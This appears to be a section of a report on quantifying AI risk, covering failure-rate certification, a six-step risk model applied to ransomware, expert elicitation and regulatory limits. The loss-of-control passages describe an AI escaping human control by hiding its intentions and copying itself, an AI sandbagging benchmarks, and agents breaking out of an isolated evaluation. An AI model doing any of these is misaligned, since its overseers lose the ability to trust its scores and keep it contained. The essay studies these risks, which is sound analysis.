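| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Five chat models | About 10⁻⁴ for one request, from 500 samples | Close to counts from 10,000 samples |
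| Extreme-value forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Claude models | The worst query in 90,000 | Off by a factor of about 50 on average |
| Rare-token methods (Wu and Hilton) | Models with one to four layers | 10⁻⁹ | Typically off by a factor of 4 to 9, after adjustment |
| Estimates from weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues) | Small networks with random weights | 100 times below the reach of sampling | Sometimes within 30% |
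| Proof | Systems with a precise mathematical model | No lower limit in principle | A strict bound, if the assumptions hold |

In principle, a proof can support a failure rate of 10⁻¹² or even zero, which no feasible number of trials could do. For example, the proof about the grid controller rules out every failure caused by an ordinary disturbance.

For today's language models, counting failures in trials can certify a failure rate near one in a million if the trials are short and resemble real use. Proven generalization bounds can't certify a rate that low, because even the tightest ones for these models leave a margin of nearly a percentage point.

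Counting failures gives much weaker bounds for long tasks. If a 12-hour research agent completed 1,000 runs without a failure, its developer could claim with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than about 0.3% of runs. The other methods in the table deal with single answers, single tokens or untrained networks, and none of the studies applied them to an agent that works for hours.

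## Estimating harm in the world and deciding what risk is acceptable

The harm an AI system causes depends on its failure rate, but also on who uses it and what happens next. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot writes working attack code for one in 10,000 requests that ask for it, and that criminals make a million such requests a year. They get 100 pieces of attack code. If one in 20 of these leads to a break-in that would not have happened otherwise, and a break-in costs the victim $800,000 on average, the chatbot adds $4 million of harm a year. A test or a theorem might supply the one-in-10,000 failure rate, but analysts have to estimate the other figures, which concern criminals and their victims, in another way.

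### How a risk model works

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method for making such estimates in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks there were 560 possible combinations, so the researchers kept those that were plausible, that past attacks resembled, and in which AI was likely to help.
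2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate, including the probability that the attackers succeed at each step.
3. Estimate every quantity for a world without AI assistance, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, usually its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI with a given score.
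6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For misuse, the model comes down to one multiplication:

expected yearly harm = (number of groups) × (attempts per group) × (probability that an attempt succeeds) × (damage per success).

An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the probability of success is also a product. Experts estimate each step's probability of success assuming the step before it worked. If either of two techniques is enough for a step, and they work independently with probabilities a and b, the step succeeds with probability a + b − ab. If a is 50% and b is 40%, this probability is 70%.

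The researchers arrange these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, with a probability rule for each quantity. The AI's benchmark scores are at the top and influence the quantities below, so the model allows for a better AI improving several steps at once. It leaves out some other connections. For example, it has no arrow from the success rate to the number of criminal groups, although a higher success rate would probably attract more criminals. If the success rate doubled and the number of groups doubled as a result, harm would quadruple, but the model would predict only a doubling.

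Modellers also have to decide how finely to divide an attack into steps. Small steps are easier to match with a benchmark, and they help defenders see where attackers have difficulty. But with each division, the modellers have to name particular routes, and they will miss some. An expert who instead estimates how often a certain kind of group gets into a network can draw on everything she knows about past break-ins, including methods that nobody wrote down.

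In the fifth step, the experts consider a series of benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve and estimate what criminals could do with that AI. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two bounds. Then they discuss their answers and revise them.

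The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert because someone who expects AI to help criminals a lot at one step may expect the same at the others. Mixing experts' answers within a run would cancel out some of those extremes and make the final range too narrow.

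To test whether expert review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests the expert reviewed the model attentively, but planted errors may be easier to spot than honest mistakes that most people in the field share.

### Ransomware at a medium-sized company

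*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. In one, a criminal group of about ten people with resources of around $1 million attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The group rents its ransomware from a larger criminal organisation. It breaks in through unpatched internet-facing software, copies the company's data and then encrypts it. It demands payment both for the decryption key and for a promise to keep the data private.

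The baseline figure of ten such groups comes from a series of rough judgements. The researchers start with about 700 partners of ransomware organisations and assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assume that 40% of the groups attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through unpatched software. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten.

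Each of the ten groups makes 200 attempts a year. Multiplying the probabilities of the technical steps gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, so the groups succeed 128 times a year in total. An average success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The total is about $102 million a year.

The table shows the most likely values, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. It includes only some of the steps.

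| Quantity | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting into the network | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
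| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m–1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–1.53m) |
| Total yearly harm | $102m (simple product) | $103m ($9m–1.75bn) | $196m ($30m–2.9bn) |

The first two figures in the bottom row measure different things, so the small gap between them doesn't show that the AI of October 2025 added almost nothing. The $102 million is the product of the most likely values, while the $103 million is the most common result of 100,000 simulations. In a lopsided distribution, the most common result can be far below the average. If harm were $10 million in nine simulations out of ten and $1 billion in the tenth, the most common result would be $10 million and the average $109 million.

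The baseline has the same problem. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the number of groups could be anything from 1 to 40, with 10 the most likely, the mean would be 13.5. Applying this formula to every baseline quantity, and treating the percentiles as absolute limits, gives an average yearly harm of roughly $160 million before any effect of AI is included. They measure that effect by comparing one average with another.

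The two AI columns can be compared with each other, and the most likely total nearly doubles between them, from $103 million to $196 million, as the AI improves. AI systems have advanced since October 2025, so the middle column is already out of date.

The ranges describe uncertainty about the *average* yearly harm. The $1.75 billion figure means that the estimators give a 5% chance that this average is higher, not that an unusually bad year would cause that much damage. They could be quite sure of the average and still expect damage to vary greatly from year to year. The researchers acknowledge that a few very destructive attacks may account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling these separately.

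Other reasonable choices would have changed the baseline a lot. Records of past attacks suggested three or four successes per person per year, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten, but the model's values imply only 13. The researchers gave more weight to how many attacks such a group would have time to carry out, which is defensible, but following the records would have almost tripled the estimated harm. They also checked that the model's ransom payments were plausible. Scaled up to the roughly 3,000 people they assume are in the business, the payments total about $600 million a year, compared with one estimate of $813 million in actual payments in 2024.

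The estimates with AI depend even more on who makes them. Those in the table come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five security specialists. Nine human experts estimated much larger increases in harm for the same scenario, sometimes more than ten times larger. The human and simulated experts mostly agreed on the probabilities of individual steps, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of criminal groups.

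Oddly, the simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI. In two of the nine scenarios, the average predicted harm fell below the baseline when attackers had the best AI of the time. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down, but the researchers think part of the fall came from ranges that were too narrow and left out the worst outcomes. One of the humans also gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing.

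Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider comparisons more useful, such as which steps AI makes easier, and hope that publishing the numbers will let critics pinpoint where they disagree. The models leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response, some of which may use AI.

### Where a guarantee would enter

The ransomware model assumes that criminals have full use of the AI, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified AI whose parameters anyone can download. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply its estimate by the probability that criminals get this access. A formal guarantee about a safeguard would help determine that probability.

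A risk estimate should multiply the probability that criminals get access to the AI by only the harm that AI adds, because criminals who can't use it will carry on as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that yearly harm is $100 million without AI and $300 million with unrestricted AI. A theorem limits the chance that criminals get access in a given year to 1%, provided its assumptions hold. There is a 90% chance that they hold, and if they don't, access is certain. The overall probability of access is then at most 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%, and expected yearly harm is at most $100 million + 10.9% × $200 million = $121.8 million.

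A theorem a thousand times stronger would lower this to $120.0 million. Raising the chance that the assumptions hold to 99% would lower it to $104.0 million.

The theorem also has to cover all the attempts in a year together, because a small chance of success per attempt adds up. Criminals who find a way past the safeguard can sell it to the other groups. They can also switch to another company's model, so a perfect safeguard on one model might eliminate the harm done with that model but hardly change the total harm in the world.

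The theorem doesn't cover how many companies leave their software unpatched or how many victims pay, so a better guarantee can't narrow the uncertainty about those numbers.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

Murray and colleagues intend their method to also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Ransomware gangs have left years of evidence, including court cases, payments and insurance surveys, so a modeller can start from what the gangs did without AI and estimate what AI changes. Loss of control has no such baseline because it cannot happen without AI.

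The historical record is a little more informative about biological weapons. Attacks have been rare enough in recent years to put an upper limit on the baseline rate, though this gives no direct information about attacks with AI. The absence of AI takeovers so far is much weaker evidence, since earlier systems weren't capable of one.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps may also give the wrong answer for an adaptive system. Suppose a system would have to complete five steps to escape human control, such as hiding its intentions and copying itself to another computer. If each step has a 10% chance of success and the system gets one try at each, the probability of escape is one in 100,000. If it can try each step 20 times without anyone noticing, and the tries are independent, the probability of success rises to about 88% for each step and about 52% for all five. The estimate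 therefore depends heavily on the number of unnoticed tries, which nobody can look up. Criminals adapt too, but investigators see the results and can revise the model.

A risk model uses benchmark scores as evidence of what an AI can do, but these scores may also be misleading. If the AI deliberately performs badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of sandbagging would matter more than any other quantity in a model that included it.

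### Asking experts for a single number

A simpler way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is to ask experts directly. This has one advantage over a step-by-step model, because an expert's overall judgement can allow for routes to disaster that nobody has described. A model that covers five scenarios with a 0.1% chance each can't produce a total above 0.5%, but an expert who answers 5% may be allowing for scenarios the model leaves out.

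She may also just be more pessimistic, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Two experts who both say 10% might mean different events over different periods, for example a pandemic started with AI help before 2035 and a loss of human control at any time this century. Averaging their answers would produce a figure that describes neither event.

A headline probability is also hard to correct when the catastrophe can happen only once, because a 10% chance of such an event is compatible with almost anything people observe beforehand. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and the yearly figures don't change, somebody has to find the mistake. A vague claim such as "AI will significantly increase cyberattacks" is much harder to show wrong. Experts could make their estimates easier to test by also forecasting smaller events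 that should become more common if they are right, such as AI agents breaking out of test environments.

People who defend these numbers reply, as some did about the Challenger launch, that every decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $10 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the company weighs expected benefits against expected harm and releases the model, it is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were below 0.1%.

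This argument works only if the company counts all of the harm. Other people would bear most of the $10 trillion in harm, and a company that ignored their losses might release the model even if it thought the risk was 5%. The implied probability is still useful to a regulator, who can ask the company whether it believes the risk is below 0.1% and what evidence it has. For that purpose, a rough estimate with stated reasons is better than none, though nobody should treat it as a measurement.

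### Numerical targets and the conditions they depend on

Some industries have long worked to numerical limits on risk. Murray and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires an aircraft to have less than one failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, which is about one per century across 100 reactors.

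These limits differ in size, in the exposure they cover, and in the kind of harm they count. One applies to an hour of flight and another to a year of reactor operation, and a damaged core doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. A limit for AI would also need a unit of exposure, such as a single answer or a year of use.

Both industries also know roughly what conditions their machines will operate in. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows from automated driving the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. For a driverless taxi, these might be daylight, dry roads and speeds below 50 kilometres an hour. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, argues that the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable to evaluate because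 the model has no such description and an enormous number of possible uses.

Her reasoning depends partly on how software fails. Electronic parts wear out at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails whenever a particular condition arises, until somebody changes the design. For example, a program that crashes every 29 February fails on one day in 1,461 over four years of daily use, but an attacker who can set the computer's clock can make it fail at any time. Its failure rate therefore depends on the conditions of use as well as the program. A good list of a theorem's assumptions comes close to defining an operating domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to be used.

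Khlaaf also objects to treating alignment as a form of safety. In safety engineering, a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be unsafe for others. She gives the example of an automated car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn, which is a requirement about what the car should achieve. A safety requirement would be that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. The same objection applies to a regret bound if the value it measures leaves out other people's interests.

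She lists fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, among the hardware techniques that are unsuitable for AI. Murray and colleagues break down attacks in a very similar way, so her criticism bears directly on the risk models. Their approach seems reasonable in the ransomware scenario, because the steps describe what criminals do and how companies defend themselves, and there are statistics about both. The objection is much stronger against a loss-of-control model, whose steps would be failures of the AI itself.

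The ransomware scenario has a domain in a sense, since it specifies the attackers, their method and the kind of company they attack. But being so specific means it covers a tiny part of what people might do with the AI. Murray and colleagues had to narrow their scenarios to make them possible to estimate. They say that a person deciding whether to release a model would want to know its effect on *total* cyber risk, which their nine scenarios don't give.

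A developer can instead narrow the domain by restricting what a system may do. For example, the research agent in the debate safety case works in a closed datacentre. An analyst then also has to estimate how likely the system is to leave its domain. That probability can't be assumed to be zero, since OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face from a supposedly isolated evaluation.

### What other industries require

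*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. One of its two lessons for AI concerns who is responsible for risk modelling. In mature industries, regulators often require risk modelling that follows international standards. For AI, nobody has settled who should build the risk models, audit them or see the results. In one arrangement the paper suggests, developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and a regulator compares the results with limits fixed in advance before certifying a system.

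Fixing the limit in advance prevents a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable after seeing how large it is, but it doesn't ensure that the risk model is right. Banks had elaborate risk models before the 2008 financial crisis, and much of what went wrong involved risks they didn't include.

The second lesson is that all five industries combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which rule out an unacceptable event under stated conditions instead of merely making it rare. The electricity grid example did the same, with a proof for ordinary disturbances and a probability for larger ones.

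Touzet and colleagues think AI should meet the same standard for the most severe risks, but they see no way to do so with current models. Engineers design an aircraft part by part and can explain what each part is for, whereas developers train a neural network on data and have only a limited understanding of how it produces its answers. The researchers therefore call for investment in AI systems, or at least components, that can be proven safe. Their survey supports the case for that research but can't show that it will succeed, because the industries they studied built machines from parts they understood.

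They also insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result. In their view, a safety case can't replace a risk model either, because its writers aim to support a particular claim rather than find every route to harm. A risk model can supply some of the evidence for a safety case.

### How regulators and developers decide

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to model "systemic risks", which Murray and colleagues list as cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. After a risk has been modelled, someone still has to decide how much of it to accept.

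Most developers' frameworks avoid that question by setting capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of skill at hacking, for example, the company adds safeguards. This is practical because a company can test a model's skills before anybody has been harmed and without statistics about criminals. But Murray and colleagues object that without measuring the risk, nobody can tell how far the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

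Murray and colleagues describe how a regulator could turn a limit on harm into a requirement for safeguards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the regulator will accept $1 billion a year of additional harm from ransomware, and that the scenario above represents a tenth of all ransomware. The limit for this scenario is then $100 million a year. If unrestricted AI would add $200 million, the safeguards have to keep the probability of access below 50%. If the scenario represents only a twentieth of all ransomware, the probability has to stay below 25%. Ordinary testing might be enough to show that safeguards meet either requirement.

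The same limit is far more demanding for a catastrophe. If a loss of control would cost $10 trillion, limiting the expected harm to $100 million a year requires a yearly probability of at most one in 100,000. Suppose a theorem rules out failure when its assumptions hold, and failure has a 10% chance a year when they don't. The developer would then need to be at least 99.99% sure that the assumptions hold. Many people would also reject this calculation because they think society should not trade the end of human control for money. They would set a separate limit on the probability of losing control.

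The regulator also has to choose which figure from the model to compare with the limit. If the limit on total yearly harm in the ransomware scenario were $200 million, both levels of AI in the table would pass on their most likely values but fail by a wide margin on their 95th percentiles. A cautious regulator would use the 95th percentile. That gives developers a reason to pay for better evidence, since narrowing the range could lower the 95th percentile even if the most likely value stayed the same. It also gives them a reason to report ranges that are too narrow, so someone independent would have to check them.

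Developers do not yet give regulators a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment. Anthropic rated the risk in words in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Words may be the honest choice when the evidence can't support a figure, but readers can't tell whether a word such as "low" means one in 100 or one in a million. In the same month, OpenAI proposed that developers should make safety cases before continuing frontier training runs. A safety case can include a probability of failure but doesn't have to, and its usefulness would depend heavily on who judged whether the argument was good enough.

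The Singapore Consensus of 2025 concluded that strong quantitative assurances about frontier systems are not yet possible, and work published since then hasn't changed that. Researchers have proved tighter limits on narrow error rates, such as those of AI judges. The ransomware model shows that harm in dollars can be estimated from an AI's test scores. But its estimates for the AI of October 2025 range from $9 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200, even though years of data on ransomware attacks are available.
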